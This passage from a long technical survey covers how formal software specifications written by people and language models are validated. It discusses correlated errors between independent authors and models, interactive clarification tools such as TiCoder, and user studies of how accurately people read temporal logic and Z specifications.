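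Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, argue that changing the language can help even if the author stays the same. One of their problems asks for the largest position at which a number in a list is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there is no such position. They had Qwen3.6-Flash write 30 specifications for it. Only five were correct, while eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every list, so a vote would have chosen a specification with that mistake.

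Their method builds two small languages for each problem out of fragments of the model's first ten attempts. For a condition such as "if p then q", one language might have a single construct for "if p then …", while the other has separate constructs for "if … then …", p and q. Both languages can express each of those attempts, but with different structures. The model writes ten new specifications in each language, and the system accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to a specification from the other language. They hope this makes the model work the problem out afresh each time, so that it is less likely to repeat a mistake.

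Dai and colleagues compared this with voting and with the method of formalizing a requirement twice that Amrollahi and colleagues had proposed. They used two collections of programming problems, the harder of which is LiveCodeBench. A specification counted as correct if it accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected the outputs of every faulty program. The figures are averages over three model settings:

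| Method | HumanEval+: problems with an accepted specification | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that were correct | LiveCodeBench: problems with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 73% | 33% | 49% | 20% |
| Formalizing twice | 65% | 37% | 52% | 18% |
| Two languages | 30% | 51% | 9% | 47% |

Accepted specifications were more reliable with two languages than with voting, but about half were still wrong or unconfirmed, and most problems ended without an accepted specification. Voting produced correct specifications for more of the HumanEval+ problems, roughly 24 percent compared with 15 percent for the two-language method. It also produced wrong or unconfirmed ones for about 49 percent, compared with 15 percent. Someone relying on a proof would reasonably prefer the two-language method, because a wrong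 specification is harder to notice than a missing one.

The languages themselves made only a modest difference to shared mistakes. When two specifications in an ordinary language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2 percent of the time on HumanEval+ and 10.1 percent on LiveCodeBench. With one specification from each new language, this fell to 21.9 and 5.7 percent. Both languages come from the same first attempts, and in most cases where the system accepted a wrong specification, none of those attempts had been right. The models were also small (GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash), so the gain might be smaller with stronger models.

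Disagreement between the languages sometimes exposed a gap in the problem statement. One problem is to decide whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, and its statement doesn't cover the case where the word to be rotated is empty. For that case, all ten specifications in one language gave "true", while eight of ten in the other gave "false". Voting among ordinary attempts had hidden the question, because 13 of 22 attempts gave "true" and only two were in the group that gave "false". Neither answer is wrong, so only the user can choose.

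### Whether separate authors make separate mistakes

Every version of this approach depends on the authors making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested the equivalent assumption for programs. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same requirements and told them not to discuss the work. The program was for a simple anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

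Let P₀ be the chance that no program fails on an input, and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. The chance that two or more fail is then

1 − P₀ − P₁

If the programs had failed independently, the failure rates in the experiment would imply that more than one program failed on about 126 inputs in a million. There were 1,255 such inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed together. Six programs never failed, and the worst gave the right result on 99 percent of the inputs. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson attributed this fault to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis. They believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or other flaw in the requirement.

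Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of running several versions of a program, and some of his former students objected that more disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. They add that the critics had never tested for independence, and that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs.

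Coding agents share mistakes too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five agent systems in three programming languages. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared across languages and agent systems, was to use the circle through three points when the requirement called for the smallest circle containing them.

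Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend having several programs vote. In groups of three, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. That last figure overstates the benefit of voting, because 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own. Any group with at least two of them cannot fail, which accounts for 10,296 of the successes. Of the other 7,000 groups, voting removed every failure in only 1,548, or 22 percent.

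*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting achieved a little over 40 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. A team that wants separate authors should therefore use different models rather than just give the same model a new prompt.

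Voting is harder than checking a specification, though, because a voting system has to keep producing answers, while a disagreement between two specifications only has to prompt someone to investigate. If both authors are wrong on the same input but in different ways, the disagreement still exposes the problem. Some safety systems worked this way in the 1980s. According to Knight and Leveson, Swedish railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red if the results differed.

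Two quantities determine how often such an alarm fails, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines both. J is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. E is the chance that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. A comparison therefore misses an error with probability

J × E

Different models can often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time across 2,485 pairs, and more often when the models were more accurate. Pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, so choosing a second model from another company gives limited protection. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian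 law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so treating any disagreement as a warning would have exposed nearly every error, though it would also have raised many false alarms.

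Specifications allow more ways to be wrong than multiple-choice questions do, and the rates Dai and colleagues measured, between 6 and 25 percent, are much lower. Their figures come from one model at a time, and nobody has measured E for specifications by a person and a model, the pairing that a locked specification relies on. People and models learn from different experience, which should reduce shared mistakes. But the students of the 1980s and the agents of 2026 both made mistakes on borderline comparisons of angles, so a person and a model may still get the same difficult part of a requirement wrong.

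## The view that intent takes shape only through questions and revision

Some critics of formal specification think most software involves questions that nobody has decided. For example, when drafts in two languages disagreed about rotating an empty word, neither answer was wrong, because nobody had decided what the result should be. If the user has no complete intent beforehand, a specification has nothing fixed to match, and somebody must first help the user decide.

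### The sceptics' case

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued for this view when verified programs were still small exercises. A requirement is informal and a program is formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step that no proof covers. Real specifications also "vary daily or hourly". When a program fails during development, programmers use what they know of the specification to change the program, or use what they learned from the failure to change the specification. The program and specification are then no longer independent, so a proof that they agree is weaker evidence that either is right. De Millo and colleagues considered such revision necessary and doubted that verification could accommodate it.

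They also predicted that no verifier would ever accept a real program. seL4 and CompCert proved them wrong, but both may be unusually easy to specify. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, lists the successes as compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating system cores. Each has a clear boundary and a purpose that its designers and users agree on, and its specification changes little as the system develops. The essay's author doubts that anyone could write a precise and coherent specification of a web browser or a word processor. The same author supports formal methods, and begins *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* with "I love formal methods".

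Galois spent several years trying to formalise PDF with the association that maintains its standard. Many real PDF files break the standard. When a file won't open, people tend to blame the program, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. The team couldn't classify most files in a large collection as good or bad. The finished specification neither matched how existing readers behave nor defined what they ought to do.

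This shows only that nobody has the authority to settle what counts as a PDF, not that a specification is impossible. A company could specify a reader that rejects every file that breaks the standard, but its customers would probably switch to one that opened their files.

Clients often haven't decided what they want. When Galois asks whether a specification should allow some behaviour, a typical client replies that they haven't thought about that situation. When a system doesn't match its documents, the client may say that the mismatch doesn't matter, or that they changed the system six months ago.

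### Specifications that settle nothing

A language model can write a specification for someone who has decided none of this. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Hillel Wayne (2026) looked at what happens when beginners have AI write specifications in TLA+ and Alloy, languages for describing a system's design and checking its properties.

One project lets computers share "snapshots" of information about security threats. Let P mean that the policy allows unsigned snapshots, and S that a snapshot is signed. The Alloy specification defines when a computer may import a snapshot, then gives two properties to check:

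canImport = P ∨ S
¬P ∧ ¬S ⟹ ¬canImport
S ⟹ canImport

Both properties follow from the definition on the first line, so checking them could reveal a mistake only in that definition. For example, it would not reveal that the specification has no rule connecting a snapshot's "signed" label to its set of signatures, so a snapshot with no signatures can count as signed. The specification also lacks a library it needs, so Wayne concludes that nobody had run it.

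Wayne calls such properties "obvious" and finds them in almost every AI-written specification. The valuable properties are the "subtle" ones, which fail only when several things happen at once or when an early step causes trouble much later. Cheng Huang, an expert, did get a model to write a subtle property, which requires that a read never return a version of some data older than one already committed. Huang's system already had a complete specification in another language, which may have helped. But expertise wasn't always enough, since Wayne and a client couldn't get Claude to write a good property about what must eventually happen, even with explicit instructions.

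This is one practitioner's experience rather than a count, and Wayne warned in March 2026 that it might be out of date by June. A stronger model would probably write richer properties, but it would still have to guess whose signatures the user trusts.

### Asking about the cases where readings differ

A constructive response is to ask the user about particular cases. Lahiri's request to "remove duplicates" has at least three readings:

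| Reading | Result for [1, 3, 4] | Result for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy of each number | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |
| Keep the last copy of each number | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 3, 2, 4] |
| Discard every number that repeats | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 3, 4] |

Asking about [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] distinguishes the three readings, but asking about [1, 3, 4] does not, because all three give the same result.

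Lahiri gives a postcondition for the third reading, which says that a number is in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. This excludes [1, 2, 3, 4] but allows [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4], because it doesn't restrict the order of the result or how often a number may appear there. The user's answer settled only which numbers to keep.

A tool called TiCoder, introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), chooses such questions automatically. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

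1. A language model drafts several programs and several tests from the requirement. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every program on every test and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly.
3. The user says whether the proposed output is right, or that the program needn't handle that input. In one version, a user who says it is wrong also supplies the right output.
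4. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer, then asks about another test.

If p programs pass a test and f programs fail it, the test's score is

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

Suppose three of five drafts keep the first copy of a repeated number and two remove every copy. The test that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 2, 3, 4] scores 2/3 because two drafts fail it and three pass, while the test that [1, 3, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] scores 0 because all five pass. TiCoder therefore asks about the first test, and if the user says no, it discards the three drafts that pass it. At the end, the user receives the remaining programs and the approved tests.

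### The study of 15 developers

Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder with 15 programmers, nine of them from universities. Each participant did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five programs, four of them faulty, and the participant had to decide which one, if any, was correct.

| What the assistant did | Correct decisions | Reported mental workload (0–100) |
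|---|---|---|
| Showed all five programs | 40% | 45.5 |
| First asked whether the outputs of two tests were right | 84% | 28.0 |
| First asked the participant to supply the two outputs | 64% | 29.5 |

Reported workload fell significantly with both kinds of question. The only statistically significant change in correct decisions was the rise from 40 to 84 percent. Part of that rise probably came from having fewer programs to compare, since correctly answering the questions left only three or four of the five.

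People found it harder to supply an output than to confirm one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues add that people might also have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it.

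The study is good evidence that concrete examples help people recognise code that does what they want. It doesn't show that questions help people work out what they want, because the participants received the intent as a written task and could ask the researchers to explain it. It also doesn't show that people can judge a full specification, since they judged individual examples and short programs, not formulas about every possible input. Two approved tests are a very weak specification, but they can help check a stronger one, because a postcondition that rejects an approved output must be wrong.

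### When every draft has the same reading

TiCoder chooses its questions based on where the drafts disagree. According to Lahiri, a typical model keeps one copy of each number when asked to remove duplicates. If all the drafts do this, nothing in this method makes TiCoder ask about [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] first, and a user who meant something else may never learn of the misunderstanding.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often a model's drafts of a program agree when the task description is flawed. They used versions of 378 short tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For 50 to 73 percent of these, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, ten drafts all behaved the same way. The paper also describes a task from a popular benchmark that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals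 and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, but the benchmark's tests expected the largest whole number.

They then simulated a loop of drafts and questions, with GPT-4.1 mini writing the programs and a language model playing the user. Across five sets of flawed tasks, between 11 and 50 percent of the tasks in each set ended with a wrong program and no question asked. On the ambiguous tasks, questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, still below the 75.8 percent the model had scored with the original wording. One reason is that the questions come from differences between drafts. If two wrong drafts differ only in how they treat an unusual input, the question will be about that input, not the mistake they share.

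Writing more drafts helps, but slowly. If a second reading appears in 1 percent of a model's drafts, the chance that k drafts all miss it is 0.99ᵏ, which falls below 5 percent only after about 300 drafts. More drafts will not reveal a reading that the model never produces.

Another approach is to look for open questions in the requirement. *CONTRA* (2026) collects a broad set of possible questions, then checks which affect the program's behaviour. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) had a model identify undecided points in 189 programming tasks, ask up to three or up to ten questions, and rewrite the requirement. A model then wrote a Lean specification from the rewritten requirement.

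The share of correct specifications changed by −4.2 to +6.3 percentage points, depending on the models, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The answers came from a simulated developer who could see the reference specification, and most real users would know less. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every role and up to ten questions, the number of specifications that compiled fell from 162 to 145. Even when the questions bring out useful information, the model can lose it when writing the formulas.

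### The reply from defenders of full specification

Defenders of full specification can accept that users often haven't decided what they want, and argue that writing a specification is a good way to make them decide. Galois's sceptical essay concedes that writing a specification tends to uncover most of a system's bugs. Writing one can also expose ambiguities, as it did with Cedar's dates and times.

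Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, turn this into a rule. Programmers in their language write only specifications, and a language model writes the code and proofs. Let pre(x) mean that the input x satisfies the precondition, and q(x, o) that the specification allows the output o for x. For every function, the model must prove two statements for all inputs and outputs:

pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⟹ o₁ = o₂
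pre(x) ⟹ there is an o such that q(x, o)

Together, the two conditions mean that each permitted input has exactly one allowed output. Lahiri's postcondition would fail the first condition because it allows both [1, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 1], so the author would have to choose an order. A specification for the largest number in a list would fail the second unless it excluded the empty list or gave an answer for it. Contradictory requirements also fail the second. Authors who want to leave a choice open must do so explicitly.

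The rule exposes unanswered questions but not wrong answers. The specification "Keep the first copy of each number, in the original order" passes even if the user wanted to discard every number that repeats. If a model also writes the specification, it can choose an order just to satisfy the rule and never mention it. Writing a specification clarifies what the user wants only if the user has to consider the questions, and Wayne's beginners apparently did not have to.

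### Partial specifications by choice

An incomplete specification can also rule out serious faults. Galois gives the example of Rust, whose compiler guarantees that programs written in the safe part of the language have no memory errors. A PDF reader could have this guarantee even though nobody can say exactly what a PDF is.

Lahiri treats the amount of specification as a trade-off between the effort of writing it and the harm a failure would do. A team can start with a few tests where a misreading is likely, and add run-time checks or full postconditions where a failure would do serious harm. Some specialised languages allow specifications complete enough to generate the code. 3DGen used one to produce verified parsers for 20 standard network formats from their official descriptions.

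*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay that also favours partial checks for most software, unintentionally shows a risk of this approach. It recommends testing general properties instead of individual examples, but the only property it gives for a sorting program is that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass that test but fail both of the essay's example tests.

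A partial specification is a deliberate choice only if its author knows what it omits, and users can rely on it safely only if they also know what it omits. IronFleet's developers, for example, documented their specification's gap over duplicate requests only after outsiders pointed it out.

### Where the two sides agree

Both sides already agreed in 1979 that, in W. D. Maurer's words, "we have no way of proving what users want". Maurer wrote this in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979), while defending verification against De Millo and colleagues. Maurer expected verified programs to fail like workers who protest by following every rule to the letter. For instance, a program might send out a check for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it. Maurer thought software needs both an informal judgment that the specification is what users want and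 a formal proof that the program meets it.

Richard Hill, who sided with the critics in Communications of the ACM, considered specification errors more serious than programming errors and much more expensive to fix. Hill also thought users notice them very quickly. That is plausible when a program visibly does the wrong thing, but not when a specification is too weak and the code happens to be right, as with IronFleet.

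Both sides also accept that specifications have to change as people learn what they want, but they disagree about how much ordinary software is stable enough to justify a full specification. Most programming changes existing software, and someone who asks a programmer to "add caching" says what should change but rarely lists what must stay the same. Lahiri counts specifying such changes among the field's open problems.

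## How reliably people judge formal specifications

All six views depend on human judgment at some point. Somebody has to read the specification, decide whether a surviving mutant matters, compare a back-translation with the requirement, or answer a question about an example. If people judge these things badly, a team can follow any of the methods and still approve a specification that doesn't match the intent.

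A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, approving a faulty specification or rejecting a good one. Let f be the share of submitted specifications that are faulty, d the share of faulty ones that the reviewer rejects, and a the share of good ones that the reviewer approves. Then the share of approved specifications that are faulty is

f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)a]

Suppose one specification in five is faulty and the reviewer approves 90 percent of the good ones. If the reviewer catches half of the faulty ones, about 12 percent of the approved specifications are faulty, compared with about 3 percent if the reviewer catches 90 percent. Overall accuracy can hide this difference, since somebody who approved every specification without reading it would be right 80 percent of the time.

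### Rules for a simple game

The most direct test comes from Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They asked 62 adults to judge rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities such as a robot's position change over time. For each set of rules, participants chose one of three answers:

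- every plan that obeys the rules wins;
- no plan can obey the rules;
- some plan obeys the rules and loses.

Suppose the rules require a robot to reach the flag by step 10 and be home by step 20. Many plans that obey these rules win, but the rules also allow the robot to walk into a red player on the way. The third answer is correct because the rules are too weak.

Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods. They all received an explanation of the notation and practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases each. They earned more for each correct answer.

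On average, participants got 45 percent right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Choosing at random would have scored 33 percent, but approving everything would have scored about 50 percent, because good and faulty rules were equally common. That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because anyone who correctly rejected a set of rules but gave the wrong reason got no credit.

Participants were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win, but they did much worse on rules that allowed a loss, where wrong answers outnumbered right ones. Siu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards approval. They suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although the question was about every plan. Some of the errors on faulty rules may have been rejections for the wrong reason, so we can't tell from the scores exactly how often people approved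 rules that could lose.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were only slightly more confident when they were right, and those familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity correlated only weakly with better scores (0.28).

Siu and colleagues also tried presenting the rules as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, though the longest had only 49 symbols.

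Before the experiment, Siu and colleagues had looked for evidence for the common claim that people can easily interpret temporal logic. They found 25 relevant papers from 2012 to 2022, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

### Making people work out examples

If people approve rules after imagining a single good plan, making them work through several might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tested this with 55 adults in a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024). In a similar game, a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the rules guaranteed a win, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

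One group answered directly. The other two first had to draw plans that obeyed the rules. They needed three winning plans to approve the rules, or one losing plan to reject them. For one of these two groups, software checked that each plan obeyed the rules.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No plans required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Plans required | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Plans required and checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

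These figures exclude eight people who had largely given up. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and drawing plans nearly doubled the time taken. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten points, so it rules out only a large benefit.

The exercise may also have encouraged participants to look for winning plans when they needed to look for a losing one. A single losing plan proves that the rules are faulty, but someone could follow every instruction, draw three valid winning plans for a faulty set of rules and still give the wrong answer. The results fit this explanation, since plans that obeyed faulty rules accompanied wrong answers more often than right ones. Some participants also misunderstood the rules. When no software checked the plans, 34 percent of them broke the rules.

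One participant had the better method of imagining that the robot wanted to lose. If even that robot couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for failures this way. They also suggest testing whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, do better than experts in formal methods.

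The average score of 65 percent is not an improvement on the 45 percent in the first experiment, because participants chose between two answers instead of three, which made guessing more likely to succeed. Participants' confidence again did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This time, however, they did not do significantly worse on faulty rules than on good ones, so the evidence that the task is difficult is stronger than the evidence that people are generally biased towards approval.

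### Trained readers of Z

Most participants in these two experiments had never used a formal notation, but earlier studies tested people who had. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1998) reports four experiments with 120 people who knew Z, a specification notation that builds on set theory. The participants were 72 academic staff, 26 students and 22 professionals. They had an average of 4.6 years of experience in Z and worked without a time limit.

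Each question showed a short specification and asked what followed from it. One, about a nuclear reactor, contained this rule:

coolertemp > Maxtemp ⟹ ¬(status = OK)

In words, if the cooler's temperature is above the maximum, the reactor's status is not OK. Participants were asked what they could conclude about the temperature if the status is not OK. They could conclude nothing, because the status could have another cause. Concluding that the temperature must be above the maximum treats a one-way rule as if it worked in both directions. Up to 45 percent of participants made that mistake on some questions of this form.

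The same misreading would hide some of the most common faults in program specifications. The specification for finding the elements that two arrays share required every number in the result to be in both arrays. It didn't require the result to include every shared number, so it allowed an empty list. A reader who takes the requirement to work in both directions will miss this fault and approve the specification. LeetProof's draft specification for rotated lists is easy to misread in the same way, because it restricted only the answer "true".

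In the experiment on "if" statements, participants chose from four answers, so guessing would give 25 percent. They got 90 percent right when the specifications described realistic systems and 79 percent right when they described abstract shapes and colours. Scores ranged from 98 percent on the easiest type of inference to 73 percent on the hardest. In the other three experiments, the abstract versions were often easier, so realistic subjects don't always help.

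Experience helped more clearly. Vinter and colleagues fitted a model in which the chance of a correct answer is

p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

where z depends on the reader's expertise, the type of inference and whether the subject is realistic. For a question like the one about the reactor, the model gives an expert about a 92 percent chance of being right. It gives a novice about 43 percent if the subject is abstract. These are rough estimates, since the model explains only 18 percent of the variation in the answers. In a thesis from the same year, *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter proposes using such models to write specifications in forms that people are less likely to misread.

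Participants also tended to choose the same wrong answers. In a small pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating one simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that a team might overlook such errors in a peer review. A second reviewer adds less protection if both reviewers misread the same formula in the same way.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, gave multiple-choice questions to 25 students in the last third of a course on Z:

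| What the questions tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Mathematical symbols and functions | 89% |
| "If … then" statements | 79% |
| Operations that don't cover every case | 63% |

Within the middle group, scores fell from 83 percent for a single "if" to 66 percent for one "if" inside another. Scores were lowest for operations whose precondition left some situations out, such as one for adding an item. This weakness is worrying because a program may do anything in those situations. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer recommend specifying every operation for all cases.

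These scores look better than those from the game experiments, but the tasks were different. The questions about Z mostly tested whether readers could work out what a short specification implied for given facts. A reviewer also has to notice missing requirements.

### Misreadings of temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after hearing a roboticist explain temporal logic incorrectly at a seminar. Neither the roboticist nor the audience, some of whom knew the subject, noticed the mistake. The study tested students who had taken classes on temporal logic and researchers who had used it. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. They wrote their own answers, so they had almost no chance of guessing correctly.

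| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Reading was easier than writing for every group. That supports having models write specifications and people review them, but the researchers still misread about one formula in seven, even though 22 of the 29 worked in formal methods. At that rate, a reader would have about a 20 percent chance (0.85¹⁰) of reading ten formulas correctly, assuming independent errors. Ordinary specifications may be easier, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round.

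One of those questions concerned a panel of coloured lights. The formula stated that if the red light is on, it will be on three steps later. In temporal logic, a formula like this applies only to the first moment unless "always" comes before it. Four researchers and four of the 2022 students read it as a rule for every moment. In a real specification, that misreading could lead a reviewer to approve a rule that protects only the first request a server receives.

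Misreadings can also make a specification seem weaker than it is. The formula "red until green" guarantees the green light will eventually come on. About half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 in 2022 thought it might never come on. A reviewer who believed this might add an unnecessary condition, which does much less harm.

Participants also judged whether particular sequences of lights satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that people did better than in the game experiment. This may be because they had only two possible answers and had to check only one sequence at a time. The reanalysis also found that sequences breaking the formula were harder to judge than sequences satisfying it, which is some further evidence of a bias towards approval.

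### Opinions and ratings

Some studies ask people what they think of specifications without testing whether they can find errors. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch. The engineers said they found it hard to understand formal notations and identify inconsistent specifications, but most thought formal methods could make their systems safer.

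In a second study, 13 Bosch engineers who knew formal methods tried a tool that explains why a check has failed. An ordinary checker prints a sequence of system states that breaks the specification. The tool also names the components and requirements that conflict, and highlights the relevant values. Most of the engineers reported that this helped them understand the failure better and more quickly. The study had no control group, and the tool explains only inconsistencies that a machine has already found, so it can't help with a specification that is consistent but wrong.

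Rating a specification is even less like finding errors in it. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to write specifications for C programs. Seventeen graduate students, all trained in the notation, reviewed specifications from five sources for 14 functions, without knowing which source had produced which specification. They rated from 1 to 5 how far each one helped them understand the program and how well it captured the program's intended functions. In a separate experiment, the researchers counted how many of 1,421 properties each tool's specifications helped to prove.

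| Source | Helps understanding | Captures intended functions | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 259 |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 510 |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 475 |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 1,022 |
| Human experts | 3.99 | 3.95 | Not tested |

The students could tell very poor specifications from decent ones. But their ratings of the specifications from SpecGen, SpecSyn and the human experts did not differ significantly, although SpecSyn's specifications led to more than twice as many proofs as SpecGen's. Part of that gap may have other causes, since SpecGen sometimes altered the program by mistake, which made the proofs invalid, and the students saw only functions for which every tool had produced a specification.

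A high rating doesn't mean a reviewer would have caught an error. The students had no list of known faults to find, so no rating could be right or wrong. They reviewed each specification beside the code, which makes it hard to notice when both differ from the requirement. A clear but incomplete specification, such as "the output is in order" for a sorting program, can also deserve a good rating for what it contains.

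### From these tasks to Dafny and Lean

None of these experiments used specifications in Dafny or Lean. A precondition and postcondition are easier to read than temporal logic in one respect, because the reader thinks about one input and one output instead of a sequence of events. But the reader still has to consider every output the specification allows. Someone who stops after checking that the first attempt at a sorting specification accepts [1, 2, 6, 7] makes the same mistake as a player who stops after finding one winning plan. Lean also has pitfalls that the experiments did not include, such as definitions that don't match their names.

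The results from the game apply most directly to plans to have ordinary users approve formal rules, as Astrogator would. But Astrogator's queries concern familiar actions such as copying a file, while even the English rules in the experiment described grid positions and time limits. Users might judge Astrogator's queries more accurately, though nobody has tested this.

Experts reviewing their own systems have advantages over the people in these studies. They know what the system is for, can spend days on a specification and can ask colleagues. Participants in the second game experiment who drew no plans spent about two minutes on each question. The studies of Z and temporal logic also suggest that training reduces errors, though it doesn't eliminate them.

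However, experts who know what a specification is supposed to mean may read that meaning into it. This happened to language models in claimcheck's experiment, and it may happen to people too. Experts have also missed faults in practice. Lahiri's tests showed that three Dafny specifications experts had labelled as strong were weak, and outsiders found the errors in Amazon's encryption library and in QBFT. These cases don't give an error rate, because nobody recorded how many faults the experts had caught earlier.

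Working conditions could raise or lower the rate. In the first game experiment, half of the rules were faulty, but a reviewer whose last 50 specifications were all fine may expect the next one to be fine and check it less carefully. The risk of losing a job over a mistake may make a reviewer more careful. Siu and colleagues point out that their experiment didn't test either effect.

### Reviewers with better tools

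People seem to recognise a fault more easily than they find one. When Feng and colleagues reported faulty specifications in VERINA and CLEVER, the collections' creators acknowledged nearly all of them. A tool could therefore help by finding suspicious cases and letting a person decide whether each one matters. TiCoder works this way, and it helped the programmers in Fakhoury and colleagues' study make more correct decisions.

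The experiment by Hurley and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because its participants had to think up their own examples. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could instead look for plans that only just obey the rules. This is possible with signal temporal logic, which can measure how close a plan comes to breaking a rule. For example, if a rule requires a robot to stay more than two squares from a red player, software could show the reviewer the plan that comes closest to that limit. The reviewer might then notice that the limit is too small.

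Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which is right. This might reduce the bias towards approval, because there is no single candidate to approve. They also suggest showing example runs beside each specification.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which the user labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable instead of reading formulas and, when possible, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it. If each label eliminated half of the candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to one. The method depends on people who can't write temporal logic still being able to judge whether a run is acceptable. That is probably easier than judging a formula, but one wrong label would eliminate the right specification.

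Faria and colleagues found that tests can also catch some faults before a person sees the specification. Critiques written by language models have helped people find flaws in text summaries, and they might help with specifications too.

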